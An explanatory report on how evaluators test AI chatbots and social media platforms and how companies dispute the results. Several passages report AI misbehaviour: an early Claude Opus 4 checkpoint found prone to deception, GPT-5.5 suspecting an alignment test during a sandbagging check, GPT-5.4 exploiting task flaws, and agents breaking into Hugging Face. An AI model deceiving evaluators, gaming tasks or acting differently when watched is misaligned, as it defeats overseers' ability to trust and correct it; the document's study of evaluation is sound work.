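That headline is based on a gap of 11 answers. If both models were equally likely to fail and the answers were independent of each other, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence that both models often gave harmful answers to these prompts is much stronger than the evidence that the newer one was worse.

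OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had improved. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October to ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI says reduced undesired responses to people in distress by 65–80%. heise's *ChatGPT* reports that in OpenAI's test on 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91% and the earlier GPT-5 in 77%. This is a good reason not to apply the Center's figures to ChatGPT after the update, but it does not undermine them as a description of the earlier model, which failed 23% of the time by OpenAI's own standard.

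Because the Center tested the API, it could also conclude less about ChatGPT, which may have other protections around the model. The Center's results still matter to people who use tutoring or companionship apps built on that API, and the developers of those apps can't assume that an update to ChatGPT has reached their users.

Later election tests moved to the products voters use. For *What's Up With ChatGPT?*, Proof News put debunked claims to five consumer products. States United's *AI and Elections* reports tests of a free ChatGPT subscription and of Google's AI, both in a private browsing session and on an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. Under every condition, the tools did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that about 10% of Americans say they get news from chatbots, while 60%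 say they read AI summaries of search results. An evaluator who tests only consumer chatbots may therefore miss the product that reaches most voters.

### Settings and early versions

Amazon raised similar objections before chatbots were common. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs, and reported false matches. The ACLU had kept the default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon replied that police should use 99%. In 2019 researchers reported that Rekognition misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women especially often. Amazon objected that they had used an outdated version and had tested a feature that analyses faces rather than one that identifies people. The complaint about the threshold was reasonable if police followed Amazon's advice, but customers who didn't change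 the setting would get 80%. Running the photographs at both thresholds would have covered both kinds of customer.

Testing an early checkpoint creates a harder problem, because outsiders often can't test the later version before its release. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying that version after finding it very prone to deception. Anthropic published the advice in the system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and said the released model was different.

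A finding about one checkpoint may not apply to the next, so Anthropic's answer could well be right. To support such an answer, a developer should first say what it changed after the checkpoint and why that would reduce deception. Saying only that it trained the model further is much weaker support than naming a fault in the training data and showing that correcting it changed the behaviour.

The best evidence would come from Apollo running its original scenarios on both versions with the same settings. If the developer instead runs its own tests on the final model, a lower rate of deception might only mean that those tests were easier. The tests also need enough runs. If the early checkpoint deceived its testers in 5% of runs, 60 runs of the final model without deception would not establish an improvement, because by the rule of three its true rate could still be 5%.

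Even a large drop could have another cause, because further training might make a model better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. A developer that says its final model is more honest should therefore let the evaluator read the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

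The finding about the checkpoint may still matter whatever the final model is like, because developers use unreleased models internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an earlier stage of development.

### How to prepare for the objection

An evaluator can address much of this before running any tests by writing to the developer. The letter should state the claim under test, ask which product, version and settings the developer considers right for it, and set a date for a reply. A short letter would have prevented LexisNexis's complaint that the Stanford researchers had never contacted it. The three requests that Thomson Reuters refused were the researchers' best answer to the complaint that they had used the wrong tool. The evaluator doesn't have to accept the developer's choice and can test another setup as well, especially if many customers use it.

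The record of each test should include the date, the exact version, the settings and any tools the model could use. Angwin and colleagues gave full version names, such as GPT-4-0613, and named the companies that hosted the models. Consumer products often don't display an exact version, so the date and time matter more, as do the subscription, the country and whether the account had any history. The record should separately state whether web search was on, because a chatbot that can look up a polling place may give a very different answer from one that relies on its training.

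Where possible, evaluators should put the same questions to the API and the consumer product on the same days. Suppose that 200 questions produce 60 harmful answers through the API and 12 in the product. The product's protections would then seem to work fairly well, and businesses that use the API would need to add their own. Reporting only the API result would invite Meta's objection, and reporting only the product result would hide the risk to people who use the model through other companies' apps.

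Evaluators should also test with safeguards both on and off if the developer lets them. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (July 2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues criticised AI companies for usually reporting only one of the two results, and used four models from 2024 to show why both are necessary. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

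OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the chemistry questions right, so an attacker who got past its safeguards would probably have gained less than from o1. Both tests were needed to tell the three models apart. Asking mild questions is only a rough substitute for testing a model without safeguards, so Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have access to models without them.

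### Checking which model an API serves

The name on an API does not prove which model is behind it. A hosting company might compress a model to save money, or a developer might update it without changing the name. Evaluators can look for these changes with a statistical comparison that some researchers call model equality testing.

The evaluator collects many answers to the same prompts from the API and from a reference copy of the model, using identical settings, and measures how much the two sets differ. The evaluator then pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the difference between those, repeating the process thousands of times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the API is probably not serving the same model in the same way.

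In a simple case, a prompt asks for a yes or no. The reference model answers yes 70 times out of 100 and the API 50 times. A gap that large would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000 if the two models were identical. With ten answers from each, seven yeses from one and five from the other would be no evidence of a difference. Real tests compare longer answers to many prompts, which makes smaller changes easier to detect.

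Anyone can run the reference copy of an openly published model such as Llama 2, so the AI Democracy Projects could have compared Deep Infra's version with it. For a closed model, only the developer has a reference copy. The evaluator can still compare answers from the first and last days of testing to see whether the model changed in between. A test that finds no difference does not prove that two models are identical, particularly if it compares few answers or uses prompts unrelated to the behaviour in dispute.

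### Transcripts and retests

Full transcripts let a developer look for a wrong setting and let other people judge whether an answer was harmful. Angwin and colleagues published all their questions, answers and ratings. An evaluator who can't safely publish dangerous answers can still show them to the developer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how the group reported harmful content to OpenAI and rarely got a response. Even unanswered reports make it hard for a company to say later that nobody showed it the problem.

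An evaluator should also offer to repeat the test if the developer provides the system it prefers. The Stanford researchers could do this in five days because they already had the questions and grading rules. But a company can fix its answers to published questions without otherwise improving the product, so it helps to keep some questions unpublished. If a tool's accuracy rises from 42% to 80% on the published questions but only to 45% on equally hard unpublished ones, most of the improvement is probably limited to the published questions.

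### OpenAI's guidance for evaluators

OpenAI recommends much of this in the playbook it published in May 2026. It wants evaluators to report the claim under test, the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and its safeguards. It also asks about the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, remember earlier steps and retry after a mistake. OpenAI says evaluators of its models' capabilities should run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, so that they don't test only "a stripped-down model interface". This is similar to testing the product as well as the API.

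OpenAI gives examples of how much these choices can affect results. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR removed successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task.

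The guidance covers the developer's side of a dispute in less detail. OpenAI says it shares advice on getting the best performance from its models, and shares the models' reasoning where evaluators need it. But it does not commit to confirming which version an evaluator tested or to allowing a retest, and its list of details to report omits the date. The guidance also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, so it would not have settled the argument over Claude Opus 4.

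A developer could use the guidance to dispute findings in two opposite ways. It might say that the harness was too weak to bring out the model's full ability. That is a serious problem for a reassuring result, but a model that did something dangerous with a weak harness would probably be more dangerous with a better one. Or the developer might say that the evaluator spent more on an attack than any real attacker would, which OpenAI warns can exaggerate a risk. The evaluator can answer that by reporting the cost of each success, as OpenAI recommends. An attack that costs $5 to attempt and works 2% of the time costs about $250 per success, which many attackers could easily afford.

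## Measuring what only the company can count: lessons from social media research

An evaluator who has tested the right system may still lack the company's usage data. The company can then object that the evaluator mistook a sample for the total, or measured a proxy that is easy to count instead of what matters. Social media companies made this objection long before chatbots were common, and in a few cases better data later showed how much of it was right.

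### Engagement and reach on Facebook

CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook owned, let researchers and journalists search public posts and see each one's engagement, meaning its comments, shares and reactions such as "likes". It did not show reach, the number of people who saw a post.

Edelson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook*, collected 7.5 million posts that 2,551 American news publishers made between August 2020 and January 2021. They recorded each post's engagement about two weeks after it appeared. Using ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, they classed 236 of the publishers as sources of misinformation. Posts from those publishers averaged 4,670 interactions, about six times the average of 765 for other posts.

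Dwoskin (2021) covered the result in The Washington Post under the title *Misinformation on Facebook Got Six Times More Clicks than Factual News*, but the researchers had not counted clicks. They had also rated publishers rather than individual posts, so an accurate story from a misinformation publisher counted as misinformation. Because there were far fewer misinformation publishers, they received only 2 billion interactions in total, compared with 5.4 billion for the other publishers.

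In March 2021, when WRVO's *Far-Right Misinformation Is Thriving On Facebook* (2021) covered the group's early results, Facebook responded that engagement is not the same as reach. It repeated this in September, according to Business Insider's *Facebook posts from misinformation sources get 6 times more engagement* (2021).

Posts with the same engagement can have very different numbers of views. A post that 10,000 people see and 6% respond to gets 600 interactions, and so does a post that 60,000 people see and 1% respond to. Misinformation publishers had 27% of the engagement in the study. If people who saw their posts were as likely to respond as other readers, the publishers also had 27% of the views. If those people were twice as likely to respond, the publishers' share of views was 16%, and if they were six times as likely, it was 6%.

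Edelson and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their paper and called for data on impressions, the number of times Facebook showed each post. They considered using video views instead, but a view required at least three seconds of watching, and 283 videos had more interactions than views.

Facebook could have made a better objection using only the published figures. The table gives the average number of interactions per post for publishers of each political leaning.

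| Publishers' leaning | Misinformation publishers | Other publishers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 12,060 | 2,160 | 5.6 |
| Slightly left | 770 | 1,060 | 0.7 |
| Centre | 1,450 | 500 | 2.9 |
| Slightly right | 3,920 | 750 | 5.2 |
| Far right | 6,070 | 2,910 | 2.1 |
| All | 4,670 | 765 | 6.1 |

The overall ratio is higher than the ratio in any single group. Far-right posts of every kind drew a lot of engagement, and the paper's totals imply that far-right publishers produced nearly half of the misinformation posts but only about 3% of other posts. The sixfold overall ratio therefore partly reflects the publishers' politics. Misinformation posts still averaged at least twice the engagement of other posts in four of the five groups, and the exception, the slightly left group, included only seven misinformation publishers.

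Facebook released some reach data in August 2021, when it published its first Widely Viewed Content Report. The report listed the links, pages and posts with the largest American audiences between April and June. Days later, the New York Times revealed that Facebook had shelved an earlier edition, in which the most-viewed link was a news story about a doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook then published the earlier edition.

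Neither edition could settle the argument with the NYU researchers, because a list of the most-viewed posts shows little about a whole category. If each of the 446,000 misinformation posts in the study had reached 10,000 people, together they would have had about 4.5 billion views, but none would have come near the top of the list. Facebook supplied richer data to selected academics, including those it worked with on studies of the 2020 election. But Business Insider noted that Facebook did not let researchers see how many people had viewed individual posts, so the company was disputing the finding with figures its critics couldn't check.

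The engagement counts had faults too. After finishing their first analysis, Edelson and colleagues learned that CrowdTangle had been leaving out some posts and returning others twice. Once Facebook had fixed the omission, they collected the posts again and got about 8% more, but the trends did not change materially. Evaluators who depend on a company's tool should keep the raw data so they can check later whether an error in the tool affected their results.

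### Counting spam on Twitter

In 2022 Twitter raised the missing-data objection against Elon Musk, who had agreed in April to buy the company for $44 billion. Twitter had told investors it estimated that fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", roughly the accounts that logged in on a given day, were false or spam. Soon after the agreement, Musk began to question that figure. Parag Agrawal, then the chief executive, replied in a thread quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk sends poop emoji to Twitter CEO in response to thread* that outsiders could not make the estimate. He said they would need private information that Twitter couldn't share, and that they could not even tell which accounts counted as daily users.

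Twitter's reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. They could use private data such as phone numbers and IP addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Musk Now Gets Chance to Defeat Twitter’s Many Fake Accounts*. When Musk tried to abandon the purchase in July, his lawyers called this process meagre for a service with more than 200 million daily users. Twitter (2022) replied to the court that judging a sample by its size relative to the population was "an elementary statistical error". Twitter was right, because with 9,000 accounts and a measured rate of 5%, chance would usually shift the estimate by no more than half a percentage point.

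But a larger sample would not correct the reviewers' mistakes. If they recognised only half of the spam accounts they saw, a measured rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 10%. Twitter had warned investors that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

Musk's side ran visible accounts through a publicly available program, estimated that a third of them might be false or spam, and derived a minimum of about 10% for all daily users. Such a minimum can be valid, because if 30% of users post and a third of those are spam, at least 10% of all users are spam even if every silent account belongs to a real person. But the visible accounts have to be daily users as Twitter defines them, and Twitter said that Musk's data included accounts that didn't meet its definition and left out others that did. Twitter also said that the program had rated Musk's own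 account a likely bot.

By then Twitter had given Musk a "firehose" of internal data, and his analysts still disagreed. One firm, Cyabra, had estimated the share at 13.7% from public data and lowered its estimate to 11% with the firehose, ABC 17 News reported. A Twitter lawyer told the judge that another analysis put the share at 5.3%, according to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of* (2022). A third firm, CounterAction, estimated 10% to 14.2% and said that data Twitter had withheld would probably show even more. Musk went ahead with the purchase two weeks before the trial was due to start, so no court ruled on the figure. Filippo Menczer, a bot researcher whom Twitter had consulted, guessed that the problem was worse than Twitter claimed but not as bad as Musk said.

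Agrawal was right that outsiders couldn't reproduce Twitter's number, but that also meant they couldn't check it. Twitter could have let independent reviewers regrade a few hundred of its 9,000 accounts, using the private data under a duty of confidentiality. Senator Mark Warner had already asked how the company would help researchers who put the share of bots as high as 15%, and Twitter (2018) answered that it welcomed their input and would keep refining its tools.

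### When companies withdraw access

Some companies also took away data that outsiders were already using. NYU's Ad Observatory, a project Edelson worked on, asked volunteers to install a browser plug-in that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in early August 2021, a month before it dismissed Edelson's engagement study for measuring the wrong thing. Fortune (2021) reported that the company also cut off their access to its archive of political advertisements, though the plug-in kept working because it ran in the volunteers' browsers.

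Facebook said it was stopping unauthorised scraping (automated copying) in line with a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. Levine (2021), the Commission's consumer protection chief, told Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook then clarified that the researchers had broken its own privacy terms, written in response to the order. Members of the U.S. Senate (2021) asked Facebook what evidence it had of any harm to privacy, since independent researchers had confirmed that the plug-in collected nothing beyond the frame of the advertisement.

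TikTok restricted a tool after the Network Contagion Research Institute published a critical report, *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023). The report compared how often hashtags appeared on Instagram and TikTok. Hashtags on general political and pop-culture topics appeared about twice as often on Instagram, in line with its larger number of users, but those on topics sensitive to the Chinese government appeared there more than ten times as often. The institute called for more research but saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok was promoting or suppressing content to suit Beijing.

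There are more innocent explanations for at least part of that gap. Instagram is years older than TikTok, so it holds more posts about earlier events. India, where people often discuss China, banned TikTok in 2020. TikTok could have tested both explanations by publishing hashtag counts by date and country. Instead, the search function the researchers had used disappeared on Christmas Day, according to their addendum, which Engadget quoted in *TikTok pulled a hashtag-tracking feature researchers used to study the platform*. TikTok said that people had misused the function "to draw inaccurate conclusions" and that it would now cover only the top 100 hashtags in each industry, according to the Daily Herald. After that, outsiders could not repeat the comparison or test the innocent explanations.

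Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes the view counts that Edelson and colleagues had wanted. But researchers have to apply for it, and most news organisations do not qualify, so fewer people can use the data to check Meta's claims. European law gives some researchers a separate right to platform data.

### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

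In July 2023, lawyers for X, formerly Twitter, threatened to sue the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research that described a rise in hate speech since Musk's takeover, Klepper (2023) reported. The company sued at the end of the month. One of the group's reports had estimated that ten reinstated accounts would earn the platform up to $19 million a year from advertising. X said the group's work had cost it tens of millions of dollars as advertisers left.

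X alleged unauthorised access, because the group had scraped tweets and used another organisation's login to reach data held by Brandwatch, a social media analysis company. It also complained that the group had relied on "limited, selective, and incomplete data". In its public statement, X (2023) said its own figures showed that more than 99.99% of post impressions were "healthy".

That figure doesn't contradict the group's claim that people were tweeting more hateful language, because one side was counting views and the other was counting tweets. The number of hateful tweets can rise while the platform shows each one to fewer people. And if a platform shows posts 100 billion times a day, even 0.01% is 10 million views. A former employee told Fortune (2023) that the "healthy" figure had most likely missed hate speech in images and videos, because the company was checking only text.

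In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case under a California law against suits that punish people for speaking on public issues. In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, Breyer (2024) wrote, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." Courthouse News reported that he took X's choice not to sue for defamation as further evidence of its motives. The ruling did not decide whether the group's figures were correct.

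X appealed, arguing that its claims were about "data security" (MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*). The appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026, and Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists it as awaiting a decision. At the hearing, the judges seemed sceptical of X's position, and one doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*).

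### When better data supported the company

Early studies of YouTube's recommendations often used automated visits with no viewing history. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations this way and found that these led fairly easily from contrarian political channels to channels on the edge of the far right, though much less easily to white nationalist ones. Ledwich and Zaitsev also worked without logging in, and concluded in *Algorithmic Extremism* (2020) that YouTube steered viewers away from radical content. YouTube tailors its recommendations to what each person has watched, so neither study could show what real viewers saw, and anyone who dismissed the critical study for that reason had to dismiss the favourable one too.

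YouTube denied that its recommendations were drawing ordinary viewers into extremism. In 2020, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues surveyed 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record what they watched. Their paper *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023) found that a small group did most of the viewing of alternative and extremist channels, and that its members already had high levels of racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw or clicked on recommendations for those videos.

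This supported YouTube on the main point, since few real viewers took the path that automated visits could follow. But YouTube was still recommending extremist videos to subscribers to extremist channels. It had also changed its recommendations in 2019, so viewing data from 2020 could not show what the older system had done.

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied the earlier period with a larger panel. They analysed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no sign that recommendations were systematically driving people to far-right videos. Their data showed which videos people opened but not which ones YouTube had offered them, so they could say less than Chen and colleagues about the recommendations themselves.

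### Measuring chatbots without the company's figures

The Ad Observatory's plug-in was a form of data donation, in which users give researchers a copy of what a platform showed them. Chatbot users can do the same by exporting their history or sharing a conversation. Unlike a test through an API, a donated conversation shows how the real product behaved with its safeguards on and with whatever it had stored about the user.

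Donated conversations are much weaker evidence of how common a problem is. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gathered a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. People who accept such an offer may ask different things from paying customers, and those with the most disturbing conversations may be the least willing to share them. Chats are also far more private than advertisements and often mention other people, so researchers should remove identifying details before anyone reads them. They should also let independent experts inspect the collection software, since such an inspection was the Ad Observatory's best answer to Facebook's privacy complaint.

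A browser panel, like the one Chen and colleagues used, is better for estimating rates because the researchers choose whom to recruit. Panels can also avoid relying on a disputed definition. Similarweb's *Estimating Twitter's Bot-Free Monetizable Daily Active Users (mDAU)* started from the online activity of panels of users, whereas earlier work had tried to classify Twitter accounts as bots. With chatbots, though, a browser panel misses conversations in phone apps and the work of AI agents that run outside the browser.

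A panel can also miss rare failures. Suppose 2,000 people each have five chatbot conversations a week for four weeks, and none of the 40,000 conversations contains a dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 13,000, which would mean 7,500 dangerous answers a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The upper limit would actually be higher, because conversations with the same person are not independent. If the danger is concentrated among 1% of users, as extremist viewing on YouTube was concentrated among a small group, the panel would include only about 20 of them. Researchers can recruit extra people from the group at risk and give each of them less weight when estimating the overall rate.

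Test accounts are the easiest method to carry over to chatbots, because anyone can open one and ask questions. They show how the product responds to a given question but not how many people ask it. If the chatbot adapts to its users, a test account with no history can also mislead, as the logged-out YouTube visits did. For YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues later built bots that first watched what a real person had watched and then followed only the recommendations. An evaluator could similarly give a test account a donor's past conversations, with permission, before asking the test questions. Comparing the answers with those from an empty account could show whether a long emotional history weakens a safeguard that works well in a new chat.

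Social media researchers' method of counting public posts does not work for chatbots. They could use CrowdTangle, hashtag searches and scraping because people post on social media for others to see. Most chatbot conversations are private, and the ones people publish tend to be funny or alarming. A rise in screenshots of bad answers may only mean that more people are sharing them.

An evaluator who lacks a number can calculate the result for a range of possible values, as with the share of Facebook views above. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of test questions about self-harm, and the test questions resemble what users ask. If between 0.05% and 0.5% of a million daily conversations include one such question, the chatbot gives between 50 and 500 harmful answers a day. The evaluator can publish that range and ask the developer for the actual share of conversations, which would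 narrow it. Replying that the evaluator lacked usage data then adds nothing unless the developer supplies the share or shows that it lies outside the range the evaluator assumed.

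## When the company supplies the data

A company can also answer its critics by letting some of them use its data. Meta did this on a large scale for studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The studies were careful, but they didn't end the argument, partly because Meta controlled both the records and the system that produced them.

### How Meta's election studies worked

Facebook (2020) announced the project that August. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose 15 other academics to work with Meta's researchers. Both chaired committees at Social Science One, a consortium that gives academics access to Facebook data. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) describes much of the division of control shown in the table.

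| | Academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and designs | Proposed and chose them | Could refuse on legal, privacy or practical grounds |
| Money | Took no pay from Meta | Paid for the studies and its own staff |
| Raw data | Checked code, watched analyses on a shared screen, received aggregated data | Held the records of individual users |
| Publication | Had the final say over the papers | Could review drafts and remove confidential or personal information, but not block publication |

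Both sides preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Wagner watched more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews.

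In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others on the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks. People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% fewer uncivil posts but 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, though such content made up only 2.6% of feeds on average. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political polarisation, knowledge or other key attitudes.

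Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the project's first papers added to evidence that its platforms alone did not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond what the papers showed, and told Hendrix that hardly anyone serious had blamed social media alone. The journal *Science*, which had titled its coverage "Wired to Split", also objected. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Meta had asked the journal to add a question mark to the title.

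### The emergency changes

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the ranked feed had changed during the experiment. Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, partly to show people less news from untrustworthy sources. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so more than half of it fell within that period.

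By a rough calculation, if the emergency measures cut untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed by 24%, Facebook's normal ranking would have reduced untrustworthy content by 22% to 32%, instead of the 41% that the experiment measured. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed about 59. Without the measures, it would have shown about 78 if they had applied throughout the experiment, or about 68 if they had applied only to the last 51 of the 91 days.

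These numbers are only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The result on attitudes is harder to adjust, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had temporarily cleaned up. It therefore could not show whether the usual ranked feed was polarising people.

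Guess et al. accepted that the comparison had changed. They replied that this might limit how far their results applied elsewhere but did not invalidate them, according to Beckwith (2024), in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*. They had also written in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures. Courthouse News reported in *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* that Wagner told *Science*'s editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

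Thorp decided that the paper needed no correction, but he still co-wrote an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). He wanted people who found the paper to know of the concerns, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. That seems fair. The experiment measured what it was designed to measure during those three months, but citing it as evidence about Facebook's normal feed goes too far.

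Preregistration could not have prevented the problem, because it committed the researchers to a plan but left Meta free to change the feed. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this freedom to look better while academics are studying it. They offer no evidence that Meta did so, and Meta had an obvious reason to act against false claims of voter fraud. But outsiders still don't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

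Another of the project's papers drew criticism from the opposite side. It had concluded that Facebook's algorithm increased the separation between what conservatives and liberals saw. A letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), argued that the evidence suggested no such increase overall.

### Independence by permission

Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission". He judged the work rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think other companies and academics should copy the partnership. The academics reached their own conclusions, but within limits that Meta set. For example, they could switch off existing Facebook features, but Meta would not let them invent new ones that might reduce polarisation.

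The limits on data were harder to see. One team asked Meta for individual-level data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, one of the academics regretted the lack of network data, and a Meta researcher replied that the team could have used some. Another team in the project was already working with a different kind of network data. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more. Wagner could not tell whether this was an example of that or a misunderstanding.

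Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that they thought the experiments were the least likely to find large effects. The recommendation had a good practical basis, because the experiments were the quickest to analyse. As a result, though, the first headlines were about how little Facebook seemed to change people's minds.

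Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, argue that preregistration cannot remove a company's influence over which questions researchers ask or what data they receive. They also say that Meta's exclusive control of the data limited replication. Approved researchers can do some checking by analysing de-identified data through a secure archive at the University of Michigan, according to the project's paper *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They cannot rerun the experiment without Meta. A company spokesperson said Meta did not plan to allow similar research in 2024, according to a WIRED report cited by the campaign group Free Press.

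Researchers later ran a feed experiment on X without the company's involvement, and PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* describes a different result from the Meta study's. X is a different platform, so this doesn't overturn the Meta study. But the researchers who ran the X experiment suspect that an algorithm's early effects on behaviour persist after someone turns it off. If so, Meta's experiment could have found no change in attitudes even if the ranked feed had influenced people earlier.

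### Half the users were missing

A separate Facebook dataset, which academics used through Social Science One, was supposed to record how American users viewed, clicked and shared web links. Facebook had left out about half of those users because it could not detect their political leanings. Researchers had used the data for two years in numerous studies, according to Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*.

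Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem in August 2021, when he compared the dataset with Facebook's newly published Widely Viewed Content Report and the figures did not match. Engadget reported that Facebook blamed a "technical error" and said its data on other countries was accurate. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes Nathaniel Persily, a former co-chair of Social Science One, calling it "a friggin' outrage."

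In *Addendum to: Research note*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured how the error had affected their own work. Fake news accounted for 10% of clicks in December 2018 in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data. If the missing users made half of all clicks, only about 4% of their clicks went to fake news. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes a deliberate omission unlikely.

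An independent panel run by Nielsen, an audience measurement company, had already pointed to a fake news share of 7% when the researchers counted only links in Facebook's dataset. Their original paper reported the gap between this figure and the one from Facebook's data weeks before Facebook announced the error, but the gap could have had other causes, such as differences between mobile and desktop use. When the researchers counted all the links the panel had clicked from Facebook, fake news made up 2.5%. Facebook's dataset overrepresented fake news because it covered only links with at least 100 public shares, and this disclosed limit distorted the result more than the hidden error did.

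### What to ask of an AI developer

An AI developer might answer an evaluator by supplying usage logs or internal test results. Before relying on them, the evaluator should ask for a dated record of every change to the system during data collection. For a chatbot, this includes changes to the model, its standing instructions, its safety filters and the rules for choosing which model answers. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1.2% of questions about self-harm in the first half of a month and 0.4% in the second half, after the developer tightens a filter. If each half has the same number of these questions, the monthly average is 0.8%, which is not the rate for either version. For internal tests, the record should also cover changes to the questions and the grading. A developer could agree not to change the system during a study, except for urgent safety fixes that it reports.

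The evaluator also needs to compare the data with a source the developer does not control. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) did this with a panel of Facebook users. Ranking websites by how many people saw their links gave a top 20 similar to Facebook's, but ranking them by how often the links appeared put many sensationalist sites above mainstream news. The panel thus supported Facebook's figures while showing how much the ranking depended on the measure Facebook chose.

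An evaluator can check a chatbot's logs by holding some conversations through ordinary accounts, without telling the developer, and then looking for those conversations in the logs. If the logs omit 5% of conversations at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 planted conversations will be missing. The accounts should vary in age, country and subscription, because an omission like Facebook's affects only certain users. To check the results of internal tests, the evaluator can rerun a sample of the questions on the public product or API and ask the developer to explain any large difference.

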